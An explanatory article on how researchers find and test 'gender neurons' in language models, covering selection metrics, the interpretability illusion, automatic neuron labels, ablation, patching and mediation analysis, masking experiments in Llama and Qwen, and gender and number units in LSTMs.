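Pairs of sentences such as "the patient is male" and "the patient is female" would show whether a neuron responds to gender or to topic. A neuron for one gender should differ between them, while a topic neuron should be about equally active on both. You and colleagues compare each category of text with the other two pooled, which reduces the risk of mistaking a topic neuron for a gender neuron but doesn't remove it. For example, a topic neuron might have a mean activation of 1 on feminine text, 1 on masculine text and 0 on neutral text. Its mean difference from the pooled categories is then 0.5 for both feminine and masculine text, half that of a neuron active only on feminine text. A small random difference could decide whether it counts as feminine or masculine. It is safer to compare feminine with masculine text directly as well.

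### From surnames to ordinary text

The invented neuron could pass all these tests and still have a precision below 94% in ordinary text. That figure comes from a dataset in which half the examples are women's surnames, which are far rarer in ordinary text.

Now take a million tokens of ordinary text, 5,000 of which are women's surnames. With the same recall as before, the neuron fires on about 4,545 of them. If it also fires on just 1% of the other 995,000 tokens, that adds 9,950 firings, and precision becomes

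$$\frac{4545}{4545+9950}\approx 0.31$$

The same neuron still fires on 91% of the women's surnames, but more than two thirds of its firings are now on other tokens, so F1 falls from 0.93 to 0.47. For precision to stay at 94%, the neuron could fire on only about one in 3,600 of those other tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues found a real case of this in a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. When they counted its activations, fewer than half were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were so rare among the non-title examples that they hardly affected the score. The mistake was mild, since headings are much like titles, but a researcher who looked only at F1 would have missed it.

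The remaining firings of a neuron labelled "women's surnames" might also be related to gender. If they fall on "queen" and "actress", for example, the label was too narrow. Checking this requires reading the texts on which the neuron fires.

### The interpretability illusion

Many researchers read only the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that responds to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. But in ten billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the token "he" inside German words that begin with "Schönhe". A researcher who noticed only the repeated "he" might have mistaken this for a gender neuron.

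Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how badly this method can mislead in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an older language model from Google. The sentences came from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from BERT's final layer, taken at a special token that BERT places before the sentence, and called each number a neuron. These "neurons" are hidden-state dimensions, not the MLP neurons discussed so far.

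The sentences that activated neuron 221 most followed different patterns in different datasets. In the Quora set, they were questions about the meaning of songs, which made the neuron look easy to interpret. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with dates, and in the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

To see how common this was, the researchers picked 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and took the ten strongest sentences for each from one of the collections. They mixed these with 29 sets of ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators then looked for a pattern in each set without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

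The result for random directions is the most damaging, because if an arbitrary mixture of 768 numbers looks as meaningful as a single one, an interpretable list of sentences is no evidence that the neuron is special. MLP neurons might be more meaningful than random directions, since they form a privileged basis, but the study didn't examine any.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction differ from one collection to the next. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region, so the ten most extreme ones tend to resemble each other even if the direction doesn't represent a concept. Third, people readily see patterns. One annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set, and another reported 1.6. The most isolated 1% of the Quora questions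 also made up 48% of the top activations, but the illusion remained after the researchers removed those questions.

Some patterns were real. Along 70 of the 768 dimensions, the frequency of the word "she" rose or fell steadily as activation increased. So BERT's final layer carries something related to "she", but it is spread across dozens of dimensions.

For a gender neuron, the remedy is to repeat the test on a second kind of text. Novels and online conversations would be good choices if the search used biographies, because they show women and men in different roles than biographies do. It also helps to read texts from the neuron's whole range of activations, including weak ones.

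### When the probe gets the credit

Some studies rank all neurons by how much they seem to reveal about a property, train a probe on the top few, and judge the ranking by the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, because a good probe can make up for a bad ranking.

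One study compared three ways of ranking neurons, using hidden states from three layers of two multilingual models. It covered 13 grammatical properties and nine languages, which gave 156 test cases per model. The first ranking came from the weights of a linear probe, the second from a probe that assumes bell-shaped activations, and the third from the difference in means, with no probe. The researchers tried each ranking with both kinds of probe and compared it with its own reverse and with a random ranking. Every ranking generally beat its reverse, so the rankings contained information. But in about half the cases, one probe did better with neurons chosen at random or from the bottom of a ranking than the other did with its best ones.

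Part of the explanation is that a probe can memorise the label of each word. To detect this, researchers give each word a random label and measure how well the probe learns those labels. If it learns them well, its accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence that the neurons encode gender. The bell-curve probe was more prone to memorising than the linear one. Searches for a single gender neuron are fairly safe from this problem, because a probe with one slope and one cut-off has little capacity to memorise names.

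Antverg and Belinkov's other objection, that a model may never use a property that a probe can read, applies to single neurons too. They tested this on grammatical gender in Spanish by shifting the top-ranked neurons towards their average for the opposite gender. In layer 2, shifting 50 neurons from the difference-in-means ranking made the model produce the right word in the wrong gender 37% of the time. The ranking from the bell-curve probe reached only 25%, with 80 neurons, even though that probe was usually more accurate. The neurons that help a probe most therefore need not be the ones that affect the output most. However, the shifts were very large, up to eight times the gap between the two averages, so they don't show what the neurons do at their normal values.

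### Labels written by language models

Reading texts for half a million neurons takes too long, so researchers often have a language model do it. OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlating the predictions with the real activations.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8. They wrote new sentences containing words that each description covers and collected text on which each neuron fires. The neurons fired on 64% of the words their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50% of the text on which the neurons fired. (Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall, the reverse of the usage above, because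 they treat the description as the predictor.) F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. Descriptions that GPT-4 had scored higher did no better on these tests. One neuron, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not on "herself".

The high scores came from how the OpenAI team sampled the text. GPT-4's score used ten examples per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "actress" but its label is "words for women". The mistake would show only if one of the five random examples contained another word for women, such as "queen". If one example in a thousand contains such a word, the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%.

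Huang and colleagues also swapped activations between sentences to test whether the neurons controlled the behaviour that matched their descriptions, such as the tense of a verb. On most tasks, these neurons did no better than randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen by how well their activations correlated with the relevant words did much better, but it took hundreds of them, and the researchers found no task where changing one neuron was enough.

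*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 ways to measure how well a label fits a neuron. The researchers took correct labels and made them too narrow, by removing half the examples that counted as the concept, or too broad, by adding as many random ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five did so reliably, including F1 and ordinary correlation. Correlation failed when the researchers computed it on a mixture of top and random examples, as the OpenAI team had done.

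The difference in means failed too, mainly for rare concepts. Suppose the invented neuron averages 1.8 on the 5,000 women's surnames and 0.1 on the rest of the million tokens, a difference of 1.7. If our label wrongly leaves out half of those surnames, the difference is still 1.696, because the 2,500 missing names barely change the average of the rest. On the balanced set of 2,000 surnames, the same mistake would cut the difference from 1.6 to 1.07. So a difference in means can find candidates in balanced data, but it is a poor way to check a label on ordinary text. F1 is limited too, because it can't detect false alarms on texts that the dataset leaves out, as the neuron for paper titles shows.

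Researchers have been slow to adopt better measures. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) still checks its labels by having GPT-4o judge 10 top-activating tokens and 15 random ones.

A label such as "woman" may be accurate for English text and much less so for other languages. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested learned features in Gemma 3 27B that had Neuronpedia labels, keeping only those that fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it. Depending on the layer, these features missed 7% to 15% of English rewordings and 21% to 30% of Serbian versions. In the deepest layer tested, they missed 35% of the Serbian sentences in Cyrillic script but 26% of the same sentences in Latin script. Karne measured activations only at the last token, so a feature that fired earlier in the sentence counted as a miss.

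### A checklist of controls

Another control is to compare the neuron with randomly chosen ones. For each of 72 labels, *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) compared the selected neurons with five random sets of the same size, making the same change to every set. The selected neurons did significantly better for 43 labels, or 42 after correcting for the 72 tests.

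Random neurons are a weak comparison, though. When Veloso and Schütze switched off 50 of them in Llama, the probabilities of gendered answers changed by at most 0.02 percentage points, so almost any real effect would look large by comparison. A stricter test would use neurons that are just as active on the same text but don't distinguish women from men.

Before calling something a gender neuron, a researcher should:

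1. Test it on people who played no part in the search, with a threshold that allows for the number of neurons searched.
2. Remove pronouns and first names, and let words such as "Mrs" or "his sister" give the gender.
3. Compare women and men with the same occupation and nationality.
4. Change only the gender in otherwise identical sentences, and include sentences about no one at all.
5. Repeat the test on a different kind of text and, if the claim goes beyond English, in other languages.
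6. Run it on ordinary text, and read examples of weak as well as strong activations.
7. Check any automatic label both on new text that it covers and on text where the neuron fires.
8. Compare the neuron with random neurons and with equally active ones that have no link to gender.

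## How can we test whether the model uses the neuron?

To test whether later layers use a neuron, researchers run the same sentence through the model twice and change the neuron's activation in one of the runs. Since only that number was changed, any difference between the two outputs is an effect of it. A doctor can't make the same comparison with a patient, because one person can't both take a drug and go without it. How to interpret the effect depends on the value the researcher gives the activation.

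### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation fixes a neuron at one value on every input, so it no longer carries information about the text. If the model then stops predicting that "she" is more likely than "he" after "queen", the neuron was necessary for that prediction.

Researchers usually set the neuron to zero, but zero isn't always neutral. The invented neuron from the earlier sections averages 1.8 on women's surnames and 0.2 on men's. Setting it to zero hardly changes its value on men's surnames, but gives women's surnames a value typical of men's. Fixing it at 1.0, the average of the two groups, removes the difference without favouring either. An average over ordinary text would be only about 0.1, because women's surnames are rare there, so using it would have nearly the same effect as zero. A "mean ablation" result is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which text the mean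 came from.

Activation patching gives the neuron the value it takes on another input. A researcher runs "The queen said that", records the neuron's activation, and inserts it into a run of "The king said that". If the model now predicts "she", changing this neuron was sufficient to change the answer in that sentence. Inserting the "king" value into the "queen" run tests whether predicting "she" depends on the neuron's usual value. Both values come from real text, so patching is less likely than ablation to put the model in a state it would never normally reach. The combination of values can still be unusual, since one neuron has its "queen" value while all the others at that point have their "king" values.

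In steering, the researcher sets the neuron to a chosen value, often far outside its normal range. This shows what the neuron can do to the output, which may be very different from what it normally does. Suppose the neuron's output weights favour "she" over "he" by 0.1 per unit of activation, and that in a sentence about a man the logit of "she" is 2.0 below that of "he". If we ignore later layers, raising the activation by 20 would make the two pronouns equally likely, and raising it by 40 would put "she" 2.0 ahead. Almost any neuron whose output weights slightly favour "she" would pass this test at a high enough activation, even if that is far above the 1.8 that is typical for women. Antverg and Belinkov's experiment on Spanish gender has this weakness.

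All three methods also need a specificity check, which tests whether outputs unrelated to gender stay the same. If ablating a neuron removes "she" after "queen" but also stops the model from completing "Paris is the capital of", the model depends on the neuron for more than gender. Researchers who ablate neurons to reduce bias need this check too, because a badly damaged model may also produce fewer stereotypes.

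### How much of the effect goes through one neuron?

Replacing "Mary" with "John" in a sentence changes thousands of activations at once. Suppose it moves $m$, the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", from +2.0 to −2.0. The total effect of the swap is −4.0. Now keep "Mary" in the sentence, but give one neuron the value it had in the "John" run. If $m$ falls to +1.6, the effect through this neuron is −0.4, and its share of the total is

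$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{Mary}}}{m_{\text{John}}-m_{\text{Mary}}}=\frac{1.6-2.0}{-2.0-2.0}=0.10$$

The neuron mediates 10% of the effect. That would be a lot for one neuron among half a million, but "she" is still about 5.0 times as likely as "he", down from about 7.4 times. An experiment that recorded only the more likely pronoun would therefore find no effect.

The neuron's output weights needn't produce the whole change. If this were the invented neuron, the drop from 1.8 to 0.2 would lower $m$ by only 0.16 through its output weights. The other 0.24 would have to come from later layers that respond to the neuron.

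The share of the effect that the neuron mediates also depends on the scale. If we count only the two pronouns, the probability of "she" falls from 0.88 to 0.83 when we patch the neuron and to 0.12 when we change the name. The neuron therefore mediates about 6% of the effect when we measure it in probabilities, compared with 10% when we use the difference between logits. Logit differences are usually the better choice, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream and the logits are close to a sum of these contributions.

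### Gender bias in GPT-2

The best-known application of this method to gender is *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), in which Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied GPT-2, an early family of OpenAI models. They took the method from statistics, where a standard example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their recovery. The drug has a direct effect on recovery and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In the GPT-2 study, a change in the text corresponds to the drug, and a neuron corresponds to the aspirin.

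They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 occupations to get 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse said that". For each prompt, they divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. They then replaced "nurse" with "man". The probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the relative change:

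$$\frac{13.1}{0.14}-1\approx 92.6$$

The logit for "she" minus the logit for "he" fell from about +2.0 to −2.6, much like in the example with Mary and John. Occupations stereotypically associated with men, such as "doctor", were replaced with "woman", and the two pronouns were swapped in the ratio.

The average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 225 in the largest. It was only 0.12 in a small GPT-2 with random weights, so the effect comes from training rather than the architecture.

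To measure the indirect effect of a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it has when the word is "man". For the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but kept the neuron at its "nurse" value. They also patched groups of neurons, starting with those with the largest individual effects. In the small GPT-2, patching 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of patching all of them. Most of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer.

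There are two reasons to doubt that this result shows gender is confined to a few neurons. First, Vig and colleagues use "neuron" for any element of the hidden state, the vector that passes from layer to layer, so the result isn't about MLP neurons. As we saw, there is little reason to expect any single element of that vector to encode gender.

Second, part of the result follows from the experiment's design. The small GPT-2 has 768 hidden-state elements at each of 13 levels (the embeddings and 12 layers), or about 10,000 in total. Replacing all 768 elements of the embedding of "nurse" with those of "man" is the same as replacing the word, so the embedding level alone, with 7.7% of the elements, was bound to reproduce the full effect. The experiment also shows that about half as many elements are enough, which is still around 400.

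Single elements had tiny effects. Even in the levels with the strongest effects, the top 5% of elements had indirect effects of roughly 0.05 at most. An effect of 0.05 raises the ratio between the pronouns by 5%, whereas changing the word multiplies it by more than 100. On a logarithmic scale, such an element would mediate about 1% of the total effect, though this figure is rough because a few sentences with extreme ratios can dominate the averages. The percentage also depends heavily on the scale. The neuron that mediates 10% in the example with Mary and John would mediate only 0.9% if we used the relative change in the ratio.

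Changing "nurse" to "man" removes the occupation and the stereotype about it, and also adds a word that means a male person. A cleaner comparison would keep the occupation and change only the stated gender, as in "the male nurse" and "the female nurse".

In the same study, the researchers replaced the occupation with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The effects were spread more evenly over the layers. Of the 100 elements with the largest effects in the small GPT-2, only about 30 were in the embeddings or the first layer. The researchers took this as evidence that the embeddings carry little information about gender-neutral reference. However, "they" after "The accountant said that" may refer to other people, and the experiment can't separate this use from the singular "they".

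A longer version of the study, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), extended the tests to five other models. Effects were also concentrated in a few components in the two models that predict the next word, and less so in the three that fill in missing words. The main findings also held when the researchers measured bias as a difference between probabilities instead of a ratio. These checks make it less likely that the results are peculiar to GPT-2 or to the ratio. They don't remove the problem with the embeddings, which would arise in any model where the researchers replace a single word.

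### The null result in Pythia

The surname neurons in Pythia are a better test of whether a model uses a single gender neuron, because they are MLP neurons and each was selected for separating women from men by itself. But ablating such neurons one at a time had very little effect on how well the model classified people. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with few-shot prompts, which contain several solved examples before the question. They describe the experiment in a short answer about negative results and give no figures there, so we can't tell how small an effect they could have detected.

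They give two possible explanations. The neuron may only reflect an earlier result, like a dashboard light that can be removed without stopping the engine. Alternatively, the neuron may be redundant, with other neurons making up for its loss.

The redundancy could come from the first name rather than from other gender neurons. The search selected neurons by their activations on the surname, but a passage about Marie Curie also contains her first name. When the model has to answer "female" or "male", attention can take the gender information directly from the position of "Marie", even if we change the neuron's activation at "Curie".

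The researchers could also have missed a real effect if they counted only correct answers. In the example with Mary and John, patching a neuron that mediates 10% of the effect doesn't change which pronoun is more likely. Similarly, ablating such a neuron would rarely have changed the number of correct answers. The difference between the logits of the two answers would have been a more sensitive measure.

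To separate the two explanations, a researcher could look for all the neurons that carry gender and ablate them together. A single search with a sparse probe won't find them all because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, a probe that uses as few neurons as possible can leave out important ones that duplicate those it has already chosen. The researcher would have to find the best neuron, exclude it, and repeat the search until no good candidates remain. If ablating the whole group made the model fail at classifying women and men, but ablating any single neuron didn't, redundancy would be the better explanation. If ablating the whole group had no effect either, it would be more likely that these neurons respond to gender without the model using them.

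### Two neurons that can replace each other

A small example shows why we can't conclude from a null result that the model doesn't use a neuron. Suppose neurons A and B are both 1 when the text is about a woman and 0 when it is about a man. Later layers combine them into a single number:

$$r=\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B)-\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1),\qquad m=4r-2$$

Here $r$ is 1 if at least one of the neurons is on, and 0 if both are off. As before, $m$ is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". For a woman, $r$ is 1 and $m$ is +2. Ablating A leaves B on, so $r$ is still 1 and $m$ doesn't change. The same happens if we ablate only B. Both neurons seem irrelevant when we test them one at a time, even though they are the model's only source of information about gender.

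The table compares this with two other ways in which later layers could combine the same neurons. The numbers are values of $m$.

| | Either neuron is enough | Both are needed | The effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, no change | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Woman, A set to 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Woman, A and B set to 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Man, no change | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Man, A set to 1 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
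| Man, A and B set to 1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

When either neuron is enough, ablating A doesn't change $m$, but patching A's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man changes $m$ from −2 to +2. So A mediates 0% of the effect when switched off and 100% when switched on. When both neurons are needed, switching A off has the full effect and switching it on has none. A mediates 50% in both directions only when the two neurons' effects add up, which is the result we might naively expect from two equal neurons.

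A researcher who gets a null result from ablation should therefore also try patching in the other direction. This would have been a simple addition to the Pythia experiment. But even two null results aren't conclusive. Suppose 21 neurons each turn on for "woman", and later layers follow whichever state most of them are in. Switching one neuron off leaves 20 on, and switching one on in a sentence about a man leaves 20 off, so neither change has any effect. A researcher would have to change at least 11 at once to find that the model uses them.

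The direct and indirect effects in the GPT-2 study offer another clue, because they should add up to the total effect if a neuron acts independently of the others. In the first column of the table, they don't. Changing the woman to a man lowers $m$ by 4, but patching A alone changes nothing, and neither does changing the woman to a man while holding A at 1. Both effects are therefore zero, which shows that A and B depend on each other. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the two effects roughly added up to the total for the attention heads that mattered most in GPT-2, since the model is nonlinear. This suggests that these heads worked mostly independently, but we can't conclude from it whether gender neurons in Pythia do too.

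### The French neuron

Ablating a single neuron sometimes has a clear effect. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that appeared monosemantic, each responding to one kind of text, such as French, Go code or US patent documents. They set a French neuron to zero on every token and measured the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Loss on French text rose by an average of 8% in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in the model with 6.9 billion. Loss on other kinds of text hardly changed, so the effect was specific to French.

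An 8% increase from one of 12,288 neurons is large and shows that the small model uses this neuron. The larger model has 524,288 neurons, about 43 times as many, and the effect is 40 times smaller. With only two models, the close match between these two ratios could easily be a coincidence, but we would expect it if larger models spread the same work over more neurons.

The decline could also have a second cause. Gurnee and colleagues argue that larger models can split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and people shouting online. If French were split like this, each neuron would matter only for some French text, so ablating one would have a small average effect. Unlike redundancy, splitting would leave a large effect on the text that neuron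 responds to. A researcher could test for splitting by checking whether the 0.2% comes from a small increase on all French tokens or a large one on a few.

The French result makes the null result for gender less surprising. If the gender neurons came from the largest model, where the search found its clearest examples, even a neuron as important as the French one would have had a very small effect. The gender experiment also used a classification score, which changes only when an answer does, while the French experiment used average loss, which can register a slight change in the probability of every token. Average loss would be a poor measure for gender, though, because gender matters mainly for pronouns and a few other words, whereas French matters for nearly every token in a French text. The closest equivalent would be the loss on "he" and "she" alone.

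Redundancy on this scale would explain why recent studies usually intervene on groups of neurons. But researchers have also tested single units in recurrent networks, an older kind of language model.

### Masking gender neurons in Llama and Qwen

In the most detailed recent experiment on groups of gender neurons, from May 2026, You et al. selected feminine, masculine and neutral neurons in two open models, Llama 3.1 (about 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (about 7 billion). They then switched off some of these neurons while the models rewrote sentences in a given gender.

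The researchers used two sets of sentences. GPT-4o wrote the larger one from a list of terms such as "adwoman", "adman" and "ad professional". The smaller set has 4,176 sentences and combines existing sentences about women and men with neutral versions written by a larger Llama model. Two annotators checked 200 sentences from each set, and both judged that at least 95% matched their gender label.

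The researchers selected neurons using the combined score described earlier, which they call an exclusivity score, and three thresholds. A neuron had to have a d of at least 0.5 and a log-odds difference of at least 0.7, and it had to fire on at least 8% of the tokens in that category. These thresholds are fairly low. Two bell curves with a d of 0.5 still overlap by about 80%, and a log-odds difference of 0.7 means the odds of firing are only twice as high. Many of the selected neurons may be far less selective than the invented neuron, whose d was 2.9.

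The neurons were concentrated in the early layers, especially in Qwen. On the larger dataset, 78% of Qwen's gender neurons and 47% of Llama's were in the first six layers. On the smaller dataset, Qwen's share rose to 91%, while Llama's was 41%, with another 43% in its last six layers. The GPT-2 study also found the strongest effects early in the network. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies measured activations on gendered words, such as "man" or "she", which a model can recognise in its first few layers.

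To test the neurons, You and colleagues used what they call keep-only masking. When they wanted a sentence rewritten as feminine, for example, they switched off the masculine and neutral neurons and left the feminine ones on. If these groups work as labeled, masking should leave the rewritten sentences with at least as many feminine words and fewer masculine and neutral ones. They counted these words using lists of more than 100 terms per category. The table shows the results for the larger dataset before and after masking, as percentages of all the words the models wrote.

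| Model | Target | Feminine words | Masculine words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Feminine | 7.98 → 8.15 | 0.26 → 0.22 | 1.29 → 1.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Masculine | 0.16 → 0.13 | 5.91 → 5.93 | 1.43 → 1.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Neutral | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.95 → 0.92 | 14.19 → 14.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | Feminine | 7.55 → 8.44 | 2.60 → 2.27 | 2.23 → 2.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | Masculine | 0.89 → 1.54 | 13.22 → 13.55 | 1.68 → 1.58 |
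| Llama 3.1 | Neutral | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.43 → 0.41 | 22.44 → 22.13 |

Most changes are in the expected direction, but all are smaller than one percentage point. The largest, for feminine sentences in Llama, amounts to about one extra feminine word in every eight rewritten sentences. When Llama had to write masculine sentences, masking the feminine neurons raised the share of feminine words from 0.89% to 1.54%, but the paper's summary wrongly reports this as a fall of 0.65 points. The summary contains the same mistake for Qwen on the smaller dataset, where the share rose from 0.60% to 0.72%. Both increases are the opposite of what the method predicts.

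The changes are small partly because the prompt already names the target gender. For example, it tells the model to rewrite the sentence in a feminine tone and to prefer feminine job titles and pronouns. Without masking, Qwen used 2.10 feminine words per sentence and 0.07 masculine ones, so there was little for masking to improve. A better test would use a prompt such as "The doctor said that", which leaves the gender open.

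The design also doesn't test whether the model needs the feminine neurons to write feminine text, because the researchers leave those neurons on. To test that, they would have to switch off the feminine neurons when the target is feminine. The reported results for feminine targets are evidence only about whether the masculine and neutral neurons interfere with writing feminine text.

You et al. also compared their method with two earlier ones, which had selected neurons for particular languages and writing styles. Masking the neurons selected by the earlier methods often caused much larger changes, many of them in the wrong direction. For one method, masking lowered the share of neutral words in Llama's neutral sentences from 22.4% to 12.0%. The new method clearly disturbs the model less, but masking neurons that do almost nothing would also leave the output nearly unchanged. To rule this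 out, You et al. would have needed to mask the same number of random neurons from the same layers, and they report no such comparison.

The researchers' own test of the thresholds gives another reason for caution. On the smaller dataset, with a feminine target, the chosen thresholds raised the share of feminine words by 0.07 points. The researchers also tried 13 other settings, changing one threshold at a time. The share rose in only four of them and fell or stayed the same in the other nine. The largest drop was 0.22 points. They conclude that their thresholds are the best. But the result for those thresholds is identical to Qwen's result in the main experiment, so they seem to have compared the settings on the same sentences they used in that experiment. If so, the increase of 0.07 points could simply be one of the better results out of 14.

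The human ratings are more favourable. Two annotators, who didn't know which sentences came from the masked model, judged 200 rewritten sentences from each condition. The first found that 85.4% of the sentences expressed the target gender without masking and 99.0% with it. For the second, the share rose from 86.9% to 94.4%. With samples of this size, neither increase is likely to be due to chance. The annotators disagreed about how masking affected the preservation of meaning. The first rated preservation slightly higher with masking (100%, compared with 98.0% without it), while the second rated it lower (85.9%, compared with 93.4%).

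The ratings can improve more than the word counts because a single word may determine whether a sentence passes. Without masking, one model turned a sentence about a police officer into "The police said she would take care of her duties." With masking, it wrote "policewoman" instead of "police". In other examples, masking introduced errors. A sentence about a chairwoman became one about "the man", which omits her position. In a sentence about a fireman rescuing a child, the masked model made both of them female. If masking often has this effect, the neurons may influence how gendered the whole sentence is rather than track the gender of a particular person.

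The ratings are therefore some evidence that masking these groups changes how the models express gender, but they don't show how much any single neuron contributes. The researchers report that gender neurons typically make up less than 0.5%, apparently of the neurons in a layer. In Llama 3.1, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, that could still be about 70 gender neurons in each layer.

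## Has any network been shown to depend on one unit for gender?

The strongest evidence that a network can depend on one unit for gender comes from small recurrent networks trained on French. Each network's internal state is made up of 1,300 units, and switching off a single one can leave the model close to guessing whether an adjective should be masculine or feminine. This result is about grammatical gender, which French assigns to every noun, including *robe* (dress) and *sac* (bag), so it doesn't directly apply to neurons that track whether a person is a woman.

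### How a recurrent network carries gender forward

A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates its state after each word. That state has to hold anything the network uses from earlier in the text. In "La robe que j'aime beaucoup est bleue" ("The dress that I like a lot is blue"), the adjective must be the feminine *bleue* to agree with *robe*, which comes several words earlier. The network therefore still needs the gender of *robe* when it reaches *est*.

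The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent design meant for this problem. Each unit has a cell state $c$, which stores a value over time, and a hidden state $h$, which the rest of the network reads. For one unit at word $t$,

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f$, the input gate $i$ and the output gate $o$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each word. The candidate $\tilde c$, between −1 and 1, is the new value that the unit could store. At *robe*, a gender unit needs $f$ near 0 to clear the old value and $i$ near 1 to write the new one. To keep that value over the next words, it needs $f$ near 1 and $i$ near 0. Any loss compounds with each word, so 77% of the value is left after five words if $f$ is 0.95, but only 17% if $f$ is 0.7.

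Because the gates and the tanh curve act on each unit separately, the units form a privileged basis, as MLP neurons do.

### The French gender units

In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) trained eight LSTMs on French Wikipedia to predict the next word. They removed each unit in turn and checked whether the model still preferred the correct gender form of an adjective or past participle over the incorrect one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

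Their test sentences had up to 11 words between the noun and the word that has to agree with it. Some also contained a second noun, as in "La robe avec le sac est bleue" ("The dress with the bag is blue"). Linguists call *sac* an attractor because it is masculine and could pull the adjective towards the wrong gender.

Removing a critical unit lowered accuracy by more than 40% in some sentences with an attractor. In the one model the paper describes in detail, unit 1098 affected gender agreement with both singular and plural nouns, unit 870 affected it only with plural nouns, and unit 958 seemed to track the structure of the sentence. The gender units mattered for both adjectives ("est bleue") and participles ("est tombée", "has fallen"), so they serve more than one construction.

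The paper is inconsistent about how many critical units each model has. The abstract gives one to five, the text two or three, and a table of all eight models one to three. In that table, three models each have only one critical unit, which affects both singular and plural nouns. These three are the closest examples in this literature to a network that depends on one unit for gender, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for them.

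Luck is unlikely to explain the main result. The researchers flagged a unit if removing it pushed accuracy more than three standard deviations below the average. If the noise were normally distributed, about two of the 1,300 units would be flagged by chance in each condition, and the plots show several units besides 1098, such as 777 and 987, flagged in some conditions. But noise wouldn't lower accuracy to near chance or cause unit 1098 to be flagged repeatedly.

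A unit could also pass this test by tracking the article, since *la* shows that *robe* is feminine. The plural sentences are evidence against this explanation, because *les* is the same for both genders. A unit that matters for *les robes* must be using information from the noun itself.

The experiment shows that the model depends on these units, but not that any one of them is enough to change the gender. The researchers could have tested this by patching a unit's values from a sentence about *le sac* into one about *la robe* and checking whether the model switched from *bleue* to *bleu*.

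### Two units for number

We know more about how such a unit works from earlier research on singular and plural. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set each of the 1,300 units of an English LSTM to zero in turn, and two stood out for how much accuracy fell without them. The table shows how often the model preferred the right verb form, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%.

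| Sentence | Intact | Unit 776 off | Unit 988 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

Unit 988 matters only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones, so this network divides the variable between two units.

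Both units depend on a third, unit 1150, which controls when they store and release the number. Unit 1150 is active from the subject to the verb, and its activity drops sharply afterwards. Its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which stops the nouns in between from overwriting the stored number. These connections are far stronger than almost all others to the same gates. So the network depends on unit 988 for "The boy near the cars greets", but unit 988 works only as part of a small circuit. Unit 958 may have a similar role in the French model.

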